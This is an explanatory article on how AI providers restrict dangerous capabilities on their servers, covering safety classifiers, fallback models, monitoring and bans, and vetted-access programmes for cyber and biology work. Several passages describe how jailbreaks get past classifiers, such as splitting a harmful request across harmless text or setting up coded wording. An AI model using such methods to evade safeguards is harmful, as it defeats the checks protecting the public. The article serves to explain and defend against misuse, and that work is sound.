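# Blocking dangerous AI capabilities on the provider's servers

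## What a provider controls when it hosts a model

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can limit what people do with it without changing the model. It can screen requests and answers, decide who gets access, and keep records of use to examine later. These server-side restrictions matter most for dangerous capabilities, those that could help a user cause severe harm, mainly through cyberattacks or biological or chemical weapons. According to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, companies rely more on measures that take effect after a model's release than on keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. They find the later measures easier to implement and assess.

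### Weights and hosting

A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Training sets these numbers, and what the model knows and can do depends on them. A computer calculates each reply from the user's text and the weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can do this privately.

Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Others host their models, keeping the weights on their own servers or a cloud partner's. Users send requests over the internet, either by typing into an app or by connecting their own software through an API (an interface for programs). They receive answers but never the weights, so every request passes through machines where the provider can add controls.

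In *Beyond Training* (2026), Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, surveyed twenty ways of governing models at the point of use and found that fifteen already rest on technology in commercial production. According to the survey, fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, can remove controls inside the weights, while controls on the platform around the model can survive it. Platform controls don't apply to open-weight models that people run on their own machines. Controls on a server also restrict users but hardly restrict the operator, and Ansari rated none of the twenty mechanisms adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

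### One model, two products

A model may be able to do things that its provider does not permit. On June 9, 2026, for example, Anthropic launched its models Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Both have the same underlying weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the launch. They also had the same price, but different safeguards.

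Fable 5 runs with safety classifiers, separate AI systems that judge requests or answers and can block them. Anthropic set them to react to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one). Another classifier covers some work on building frontier models, the most capable ones. When a classifier reacts in the Claude apps, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers as a fallback.

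Anthropic first released Mythos 5 to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of critical software, with the cyber safeguards lifted. For selected biologists, it planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber safeguards on. The same weights could therefore serve three groups of users, with different safeguards for each.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 get similar test scores except in areas where Fable's classifiers intervene. On exploit development, which means turning a software flaw into a working attack, Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8. Fable 5 performed at about the level of Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because Opus was answering the flagged requests. When Anthropic switched off this fallback and blocked the flagged requests instead, Fable 5 made no progress on the offensive tasks, though those tests did not include attempts to evade the classifiers.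 Anthropic has kept the arrangement for the successors to both products, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On one test of scientific research they score 74.6% and 75.3% respectively, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene.

Outsiders, however, can measure only what the provider lets through. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, a programming test, the fallback rate was 100%. A low score for a hosted model may therefore reflect a weak model or a strict filter, and a tester without special access cannot always tell which.

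A developer can try to keep a capability out of a model by filtering the training data, or remove it from a finished model through unlearning. If either works, the capability is missing for every user. A server-side restriction leaves the capability in the weights. The provider can loosen the limits for one customer and tighten them for another on the same day, but anyone who gets past the controls or steals the weights has the full model. Anthropic concedes that a sophisticated, well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for instance through theft, but it did not think states were prioritizing such attempts.

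### The path of a request

Suppose someone sends Fable 5 a question about a software flaw. Providers arrange their systems differently, but the question will typically pass through most of the following stages.

The account check comes first. It uses the account's identity and whatever the provider has verified about its holder, such as an employer or a line of work, and doesn't need the question itself. The check can turn the user away or determine which model and safeguards apply. If the question comes from a Glasswing partner with access to Mythos 5, the cyber safeguards are off, while the same question from an ordinary subscriber goes to Fable 5 and its classifiers. Loosening restrictions for users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked is called trusted access.

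Next is the input filter, a classifier that screens the question before it reaches the model. It judges the question by its text, which may not show why the user is asking. If the classifier flags the question, the response depends on the product. In Anthropic's own apps, the question falls back to Opus, and a notice tells the user which model answered. The main API blocks the question by default and returns a reason and a category that the developer's software can read. Developers can opt in to an automatic fallback.

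The model may still decline a question that passes the filter, because of refusal training. Developers train a model on examples of requests it should decline, or reward it for declining them. The model uses the whole conversation, including any documents the user has supplied, and it can answer in part or explain why it will not. But refusal training is stored in the weights, so it is not strictly a server-side restriction, and anyone who has the weights can try to train it away. Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of the model, without this training, for some of its danger tests.

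An output filter can then check the text the model has produced, which was not available to the input filter. This helps because the model may give a dangerous level of detail in response to a vague question, or a harmless reply to an alarming one. The filter can stop the answer or hold it back, provided it acts before the user has read the important part.

The provider may also store the exchange. For Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, Anthropic requires all traffic to be stored for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms. It promises not to train new models on this data, to log every time a person looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Some business customers previously had zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider does not store their requests and answers. Because of the new rule, some outside evaluators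 withheld their confidential test questions from Fable 5. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic has announced an alternative in which automated monitoring runs on records in the customer's own infrastructure.

Review comes last, hours or days later. A reviewer or an automated system can compare many requests and find a pattern that no single request reveals. The provider can use what it learns to correct the filters, and it can ban the account, although the user keeps any answers already received.

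The later stages exist because the earlier ones sometimes fail. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. Its stated aim is to make the remaining ones so slow and costly that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. It needs the stored records as well as the classifiers to do this. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from an AI governance research institute, accordingly treats monitoring and access control as a separate level from changes to the model and the tests that inform its release.

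### Dual use, false positives and uplift

Much of the knowledge at issue is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. A defender who wants to repair a flaw and an attacker who wants to exploit it may ask the same question in the same words, so some errors are unavoidable. A provider can reduce false positives, which are harmless requests that the filter blocks, but the filter will then miss more of the harmful ones.

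When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Dianne Penn, a head of product at the company, acknowledged in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* that some legitimate scientific and security work would go to Opus 4.8 as a result. The safeguards acted in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that average includes many people who never ask about biology or security. A working biologist would have been switched to Opus 4.8 far more often, since Anthropic applied this fallback to most requests in biology and chemistry.

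Whether a restriction is worth such costs depends partly on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with other available tools. If a search engine gives the same help, blocking the model achieves little. One of Anthropic's tests gives an idea of the size of this uplift. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to design a defence for a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that plans like these would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

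The exercise involved only six teams, the time saved is the graders' estimate, and no group worked unaided for comparison. Although the exercise had a wholly beneficial purpose, Anthropic considered it the strongest single sign, among its tests, that the model might replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel biological weapon. It concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of that threshold, but called the judgement much less clear than for earlier models.

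### What the safeguards hold back

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested how well OpenAI's models could carry out cyberattacks with their cyber safeguards switched off, and published the results on December 1, 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy as the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network built for practice attacks. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberately planted way in, and the models received a goal but no human help.

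GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. The fastest solution that Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, mentions took 5 hours and 18 minutes, at an estimated $50 in model usage. The typical cost was higher, though still small for an intrusion of this kind:

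| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

Progress was also fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, became the first model to finish a much easier AISI range, a small and weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of its 10 attempts.

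Several conditions of the Zero Energy test favoured the attacker. The network's machines had automated protection, but no security staff or AI system responded to the intrusion. A setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, and one standard Windows protection was off. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that the network was small and entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations now depend on cloud services. However, AISI thought that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could each have improved the models' results. The test is evidence of the models' capability, but AISI did not measure how much they would help a human attacker.

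AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability. Under OpenAI's rules, a model earns that rating if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal alone. Zero Energy bears mainly on the second route, and it was a simulation. The figures show how much now depends on the models' safeguards, which are on in public use. As AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) makes plain, the figures therefore don't measure what a member of the public can get from either model.

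### Four positions

People who agree that such capabilities are dangerous still disagree about what a provider should do. Some would open the model to everyone and block dangerous requests and answers. Others would reserve the dangerous capabilities for people whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. Those who distrust both kinds of control would remove the capability from the weights or withhold the model. Others would restrict less, because blocking also hampers defenders and researchers, and would work on other defences instead, such as repairing vulnerable software sooner.

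## The case for filtering dangerous requests and answers

Supporters of filtering note that most people want help with code, documents or research, and that few requests relate to weapons or computer intrusion. If a separate system can block the dangerous requests, the provider can offer a powerful model to everyone.

Anthropic's releases in 2026 followed this reasoning. In April it gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders and providers of critical software, hoping to offer the same abilities to all users once its safeguards were strong enough to prevent misuse. It released Fable 5 two months later, and Dianne Penn told Fortune (2026) that greater confidence in the safeguards was a large part of the reason. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the same reason for releasing the newer model to the public.

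Filtering can also let a provider release a model sooner, because the provider can launch with a crude, very broad filter and narrow it later. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. That delay would have affected all users, including the many who never ask about biology.

### Rules, examples and two classifiers

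Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the first version, which they designed mainly to stop universal jailbreaks. They reasoned that novices who want to build a weapon need reliable answers, because they can't check them, and detailed help with nearly every step of a long process. Unlike a trick that unlocks one answer, a universal jailbreak provides this kind of help.

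They illustrated the point with a simplified model of a process with many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps is about 0.6%. That is the chance with one try per step. An attacker who can keep trying will do better, so the case for filtering also depends on how the provider handles repeated attempts.

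The developers first write a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language about what to allow and what to block. The rules for chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of school chemistry and household chemicals but forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Without the permitted categories, the classifier blocks too many harmless questions.

A language model then turns the rules into training examples. Sharma and colleagues used a helpful-only model, one without refusal training, to write requests across all the categories. For each request, it wrote both harmful and harmless answers. Another model removed any examples in which the first had refused by accident. The developers then made more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also used a model to generate further attacks and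 added a large pool of harmless text from contractors. Classifiers generally improved with more training data and more ways of altering it.

The developers trained an input classifier and an output classifier on these examples, each a language model adapted for the task. The input classifier also blocks requests that try to set up a coded language with the model, because the output classifier receives only the answer and could fail to decode it.

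Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and users usually see each token as it appears. After each token the main model writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. An error in an early test system let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer, so the mechanism that stops the text needs testing too.

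Training a classifier to judge unfinished text raises a technical problem. The developers know whether each complete answer is harmful, but the classifier must predict this from the beginning alone. They could train it on its score at the current token or on its highest score so far. The highest score matches how the system works in use, since one high score ends the answer for good. However, training on it is unstable, because only the highest-scoring token affects the result. Sharma and colleagues therefore blended the two:

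p = (1 − ω) × current score + ω × highest score so far

They started with ω at 0 and raised it steadily to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

Finally, the researchers tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreak attempts without exceeding fixed limits on false positives. In automated tests, the finished system blocked 95% of attempts, compared with 14% for the model's refusal training alone. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

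### Judging an answer in its conversation

A provider that uses separate input and output classifiers assumes that harm will be visible in either the request or the answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that this assumption can fail. Some attackers scattered pieces of a harmful request through a longer, harmless text. Others got the model to word its answer so that only someone who had also read the request would understand it.

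These attacks often made the model less useful to the attacker. On GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. Cunningham and colleagues took the gap between the two attacks as a sign that attackers could probably find methods that weaken the model less.

The remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. An answer that seems innocent by itself can look harmful beside the request that produced it. The classifier first assesses the request alone, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes. In human testing, attackers found serious weaknesses at less than half the previous rate. But the exchange classifier was a larger model than the old output classifier, and the system cost 50% more to run.

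To reduce computation, the researchers arranged two classifiers in a cascade. A small one checks all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a larger one. Because the small classifier never refuses anything itself, the developers can make it very sensitive. If it flags a harmless exchange, the larger classifier checks that exchange too, and the user may not notice.

The average cost of checking an exchange is c₁ + f·c₂, where c₁ is the cost of the first stage, c₂ is the cost of the second, and f is the share of traffic that reaches the second. As a made-up example, if the first stage costs 1 unit, the second costs 40, and 2% of traffic reaches the second, the average cost is 1 + 0.02 × 40 = 1.8 units, compared with 40 if the larger, second-stage classifier checked everything.

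In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the second stage used about three times as much compute per exchange as the first and received about 10% of traffic. The formula gives 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units, of which the first stage accounts for 77%, matching the share they report. Sending less traffic to the second stage would therefore have saved little compute, so the next large saving had to come from the first stage. The design also has a weakness in that the second stage never checks an exchange that the first one misses.

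### Probes on the model's own activations

The cheaper first stage came from computations that the main model does anyway. As a model processes each token, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers called activations, which it normally uses and discards. A linear probe is a small formula that turns these numbers into a probability of harm:

pₜ = σ(w · aₜ + b)

Here aₜ is the list of activations at token t, and w is a list of learned weights, one for each activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, then adds up the results and a learned constant, b. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts this total, z, into a probability between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 50%, and a total of 3 gives about 95%.

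Checking requests and answers with a probe takes very little computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe on every layer would need about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate classifier, with 4 billion weights, would need about 8 billion. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model.

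The probe also has to score text before it is complete. If two conversations share a harmless opening and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% during that opening. The researchers instead gave the most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored highest for harm, so the opening hardly counted. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word would not trigger the filter. Each change improved the probe, and using both worked best.

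On about 7,000 exchanges recorded from earlier human attacks, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests, and none of the recorded attackers had been trying to fool a probe. Combining the probe with the separate classifier worked better than using either alone, because the two tended to make different mistakes.

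The final system uses both the probe and the classifier. The probe checks every exchange and escalates those that score above a threshold. The second stage then combines the two scores, giving 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or roughly 1 in every 100 of those escalated.

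The successive designs compare as follows, with the cost of the first version set at 100:

| System | How it checks an exchange | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| First version | Request and answer separately | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | Answer together with its request | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | Small classifier first, about 10% escalated | 27.8 |
| Probe and classifier | Probe first, about 5.5% escalated | 3.5 |

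Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the computation when it protects Claude Opus 4. The company also expects probes trained on a model's activations to be harder to fool, since an attacker can shape the model's text more easily than its activations. But a probe trained on one model can't be reused directly on another, so each new model needs its own.

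### The safety margin in Fable 5

Anthropic describes Fable 5's classifiers as an extension of this work to more subjects. A classifier gives a score, so besides building it, the provider must choose how suspicious a request has to look before the system blocks it.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
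| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, authorised practice attacks | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, repairing known flaws, studying attack logs | Allow, though the filter blocks some by mistake |

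The safety margin lies mostly in the third category and extends into the fourth. Anthropic would prefer to allow many of the requests in this margin, but *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request must look very clearly safe to get through. The company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A wide margin also limits the damage from minor jailbreaks. Someone who gets slightly past the classifier may reach only requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic judged that the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 had reached only requests in the margin or ambiguous ones beyond it. A more serious jailbreak would unlock a specific harmful task or a whole class of them.

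The initial safety margin covered almost all of biology. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the day after launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model. In August, after consulting experts, Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, then generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests, and everyday health questions became much less likely to cause one. Professional biologists gained less because Fable still sends much of virology, toxicology and drug design to the weaker model.

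### Why a fallback permits a wider filter

A fallback makes a margin this wide easier to defend. It usually gives a harmless user who is blocked a useful answer, so each false positive does less harm and the provider can accept more of them.

A provider can justify blocking more requests if it offers users a fallback instead of refusing outright. Let q be the probability that a request is harmful, H the harm from answering it if it is, and C the loss to the user from blocking it if it isn't. Blocking is worthwhile when q × H is greater than (1 − q) × C. Suppose that H is 1,000 and that C is 10 for an outright refusal. The provider should then block any request with more than about a 1% chance of being harmful. If a fallback reduces C to 2, the cut-off drops to about 0.2%. These numbers are invented, but any fallback that reduces C lowers the cut-off.

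Sending a blocked request to a weaker model prevents harm only if that model can't do the dangerous task. Axios reported at the launch that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic has since moved biology and chemistry fallbacks to the newer Opus 5, which it considers less capable in biology than Fable, while offensive cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8. The Opus models also have their own safeguards and can block a request a second time. As fallback models improve, the provider has to recheck that they are weak enough in the dangerous areas.

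Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so text that the user never typed can cause a switch. After a switch, the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back. If the original request is still in the conversation, it may trigger the filter again. If users turn off automatic switching, a blocked request pauses the conversation instead.

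When a provider tells users about a fallback, attackers also learn that the filter has reacted and can adjust their next attempt. For this reason, Anthropic at first planned to hide one safeguard in Fable 5, which would have given worse answers to requests that seemed to concern the development of frontier models. Researchers objected strongly, partly because they could no longer trust their own tests of the model, and Anthropic reversed the plan within days of the launch. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, the company explained that people can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be more robust and take longer to build. It said it had chosen hidden ones to release the model quickly, and called that the wrong trade-off.

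Anthropic now charges for some of this probing. It bills for requests about biology, distillation and frontier model development that the filters block before the model has written anything. These categories have the fewest false positives, and the company says it wants to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

### Catching attackers who keep trying

A filter that stops 90% of attempts gives limited protection if an attacker can keep trying indefinitely. In *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris argue that a provider can prevent catastrophic misuse without an unbreakable model, as long as the provider can detect attempts and ban the people who make them. They wrote the essay when Claude 2 and GPT-4 were the leading models and progress against jailbreaks had been slow.

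The essay's main example is a small group that wants to make a biological weapon but lacks top experts. Greenblatt and Shlegeris assume that such a group would need many hours of advice, and so at least hundreds of requests, possibly thousands. The provider needs to catch only one of them, so the attackers have to get past both the model that answers and the systems that monitor it every time. They also can't practise much without risking a ban.

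If the provider catches each attempt with probability p, an account survives n attempts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1 and n = 20, that is about 12%. In Greenblatt and Shlegeris's example, monitoring catches only 5% of harmful requests, but the attacker needs 100 of them, so the provider has a 99.4% chance of catching the attacker before they finish. The table gives the chance that an account survives under different assumptions. All the figures are illustrative.

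| Chance of catching each attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |

Filters make monitoring more effective by forcing attackers to make more attempts, each of which the provider might notice. Suppose an attacker needs 20 useful answers and the filter lets through one attempt in five. The attacker then has to make about 100 attempts instead of 20. If the provider has a 5% chance of detecting each attempt, the attacker's chance of going undetected drops from 36% to 0.6%.

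The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which may not be true in practice. An attacker who finds a method that the monitors never recognise can use it repeatedly. If 10% of attackers have such a method, at least 10% will avoid a ban however many requests they make. Greenblatt and Shlegeris would therefore use several different monitors, some of which read only part of each exchange, so that one trick is less likely to fool them all. The formula also assumes that a banned attacker can't return with a new account, which would reset the count.

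The number of requests an attacker needs matters just as much. Greenblatt and Shlegeris acknowledge that between 1 and 30 requests could be dangerous if a model helps through a few exceptionally good answers. They doubt that such help would add much, but admit that the disagreement might depend on this point. An attacker who needs only 5 attempts, each with a 10% chance of detection, has a 59% chance of escaping notice.

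A large number of attackers would also weaken the scheme. If 200 people each had a 0.6% chance of success, on average about one would succeed. The essay proposes setting a limit in advance. For example, if the authorities had more than three open investigations into attempts to build biological weapons with the company's models, the company would have to shut down the service or make its monitoring much more reliable.

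In the full plan for biology, the developer would keep sensitive biological data out of the main model and offer a separate, more expensive model to users who need it. Those users would have to prove their identity, for instance with a passport. Automated monitors would rank their requests, and human experts would read the most suspicious ones, perhaps 1%. The provider would ban anyone found attempting misuse or a jailbreak, and report suspected bioterrorists to the police. It could also divert suspicious requests to a weaker model, with a lower threshold for suspicion than for human review. For example, experts might read the most suspicious 0.2% of requests while the system diverts or rejects the top 2%.

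Before relying on the system, the company would test it with teams of biologists and AI specialists who know its general design. The system would pass if every team had a very high probability of being caught by the time it had made about 50 varied bioterrorism requests. This test measures detection over a series of requests, whereas most jailbreak tests measure whether an attacker gets an answer.

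In the essay, Greenblatt and Shlegeris were less worried about cybercrime. They expected AI to do harm there mainly by making hackers' labour cheaper, so serious damage would require a very large volume of use. They suggested that it might be enough to keep criminal requests to no more than 100,000 to hold losses below $100 million. They assumed that models would not be vastly better than human hackers, but the cheap, unaided takeovers in AISI's Zero Energy test make that assumption less safe. Such an attack still involves many steps that a monitor could catch, but it can be over within hours. A human reviewer who reads the records the next day would be too late to stop it, so providers have to rely more on automatic filters.

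The plan also reduces customers' privacy. Greenblatt and Shlegeris accept that customers may object to staff reading their requests, and suggest that companies should stop people from expecting privacy when they use powerful models. They were also unsure whether a provider could demand proof of identity from everyone who uses its main service, though they concede that bans might not work well without it. As a fallback, they suggest estimating the total damage from misuse and requiring identification once it passes a set level.

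## The case for restricting by user

Proof of identity lets a provider respond differently to the same request from different people. A hospital's security team may ask for a working attack on its own patient database to find out how serious a flaw is, and a blackmailer may ask for the same attack. A filter can't distinguish the two requests by their text alone, so supporters of restricting by user conclude that access to dangerous capabilities should depend on who is asking.

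The earlier rule, to block when q × H is greater than (1 − q) × C, can express this argument. The invented values are still 1,000 for the harm H and 10 for the cost C of an outright refusal. If 5% of the anonymous users who ask for an attack mean harm, q is 0.05, the two sides are 50 and 9.5, and the provider should block. If only 0.1% of verified security testers mean harm, the sides are 1 and about 10, and the provider should answer. But the argument depends on reliable checks, because if 2% of verified accounts belong to impostors or thieves, the left side rises to 20 and the provider should block the testers too.

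### Structured access

The idea predates current models. "Structured access", a 2022 paper by the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane, describes a middle option between publishing a model and keeping it secret. The developer lets others use the model through an interface that limits what they can do and stops them from altering or copying it. GPT-3 was an early example. From 2020, OpenAI offered it through an API and reviewed what applicants planned to build.

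Filters and user checks both fit Shevlane's description. In 2026 the large providers built formal programmes for sorting their users. OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), that was also the month the company first released a model it treated as "High" in cyber capability, one level below Critical. Anthropic followed in April with Project Glasswing. In September, Google offered its Gemini 4 Argon model to vetted defenders first (Riley, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, 2026).

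Filters created some of the demand for less-restricted models. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models.

### Anthropic's cyber programmes

Anthropic started Project Glasswing with a group of organisations. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. These organisations could use the Mythos Preview model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. The model had already found thousands of severe flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair such flaws before attackers had a comparable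 model.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries to Project Glasswing, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) adds that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly received access too. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the company did not open the model to everyone because, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built cyber safeguards robust enough for that, and it was hard to make them both strong and precise. Fable 5 came out a week later with broad, imprecise filters, so security professionals still needed another way to access the blocked capabilities.

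Most of them now apply to the Cyber Verification Program. It originally loosened the safeguards only on Anthropic's less capable Opus and Sonnet models. On October 6, 2026 Anthropic added Mythos models, split the programme into three tiers and announced that Glasswing's members would move to the highest one. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules:

| Tier | Work it opens up | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
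|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to intrusions, analysing malware, confirming that flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised practice attacks, building exploits and attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised practice attacks on critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

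Individual applicants must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Persona, an outside company, collects and stores these images for Anthropic. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number, and describe their security work.

For Red Team Access, an organisation must also show that it does offensive work professionally. A testing firm can cite a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof must be at least a year old, employ at least two certified testers, and supply a redacted report, a statement of work or a client reference. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access, and running a power grid is not enough to qualify.

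Approval lifts only some of the restrictions. Every tier forbids extortion, mass destruction of data, physical damage and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working. The biology safeguards stay on, and the cyber classifiers may still block permitted work by mistake. Anthropic stores members' traffic to look for misuse, though some customers are exempt. By default, members may work only on their own organisation's systems and on independent research such as bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. A firm that wants to serve clients needs separate approval for each service. Anthropic also sets rules for logins and access keys to guard against account theft.

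Defenders outside the programme can still get some of the benefit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer the model directly, and that the risk is much lower if they receive only a finished result, such as a patch. For example, the company's Claude Security service runs Mythos 5 on a business customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but the customer can't ask the model for an attack. A list of flaws would also help an attacker, so this safeguard depends largely on customers scanning only code they own.

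### Access for biologists

In biology, providers look more closely at institutions. They can ask whether a laboratory has safety officers, secure storage and rules for approving experiments, which checking a person's passport would not reveal.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and how they want to use the models. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still monitors them and blocks help with weapons. An institution asks its account representative for an application, so a scientist whose employer is not a customer has no obvious way to apply.

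OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar programme, Trusted Access for Biology Research. It also gives examples of the dual-use help that OpenAI restricts for everyone else, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus or improving a method for growing a toxin. A vaccine researcher might routinely need help with the virus experiment.

Anthropic started later. When it announced that it was setting up an access programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants, Fable's filters still restricted professional biologists. Life scientists can now apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program.

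### The two tiers of Daybreak

Trusted Access for Cyber is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's wider programme for defenders. In August 2026 OpenAI divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes both tiers in detail.

Blue removes the cyber filters around a general model, GPT-5.6 Sol at the time. OpenAI recommends Blue to most defenders, for work such as reviewing code and responding to intrusions. But the model's refusal training is in its weights, so it still declines some requests, including some for practice attacks on live systems. For Red, OpenAI therefore trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less often and do specialised security work better. OpenAI can grant Blue access by changing a setting on its servers, but Red access requires a model with different weights.

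Members of Red gained more from being allowed to make advanced requests than from using a more skilled model. OpenAI tested the models on requests for advanced offensive work, such as getting past a login or combining several flaws into one attack. Sol with Blue access completed 2% of the requests, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. Results on tests of ability were mixed. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on one test of turning known flaws into attacks, but Sol did better on a harder version of that test and wrote better reports on the flaws it found.

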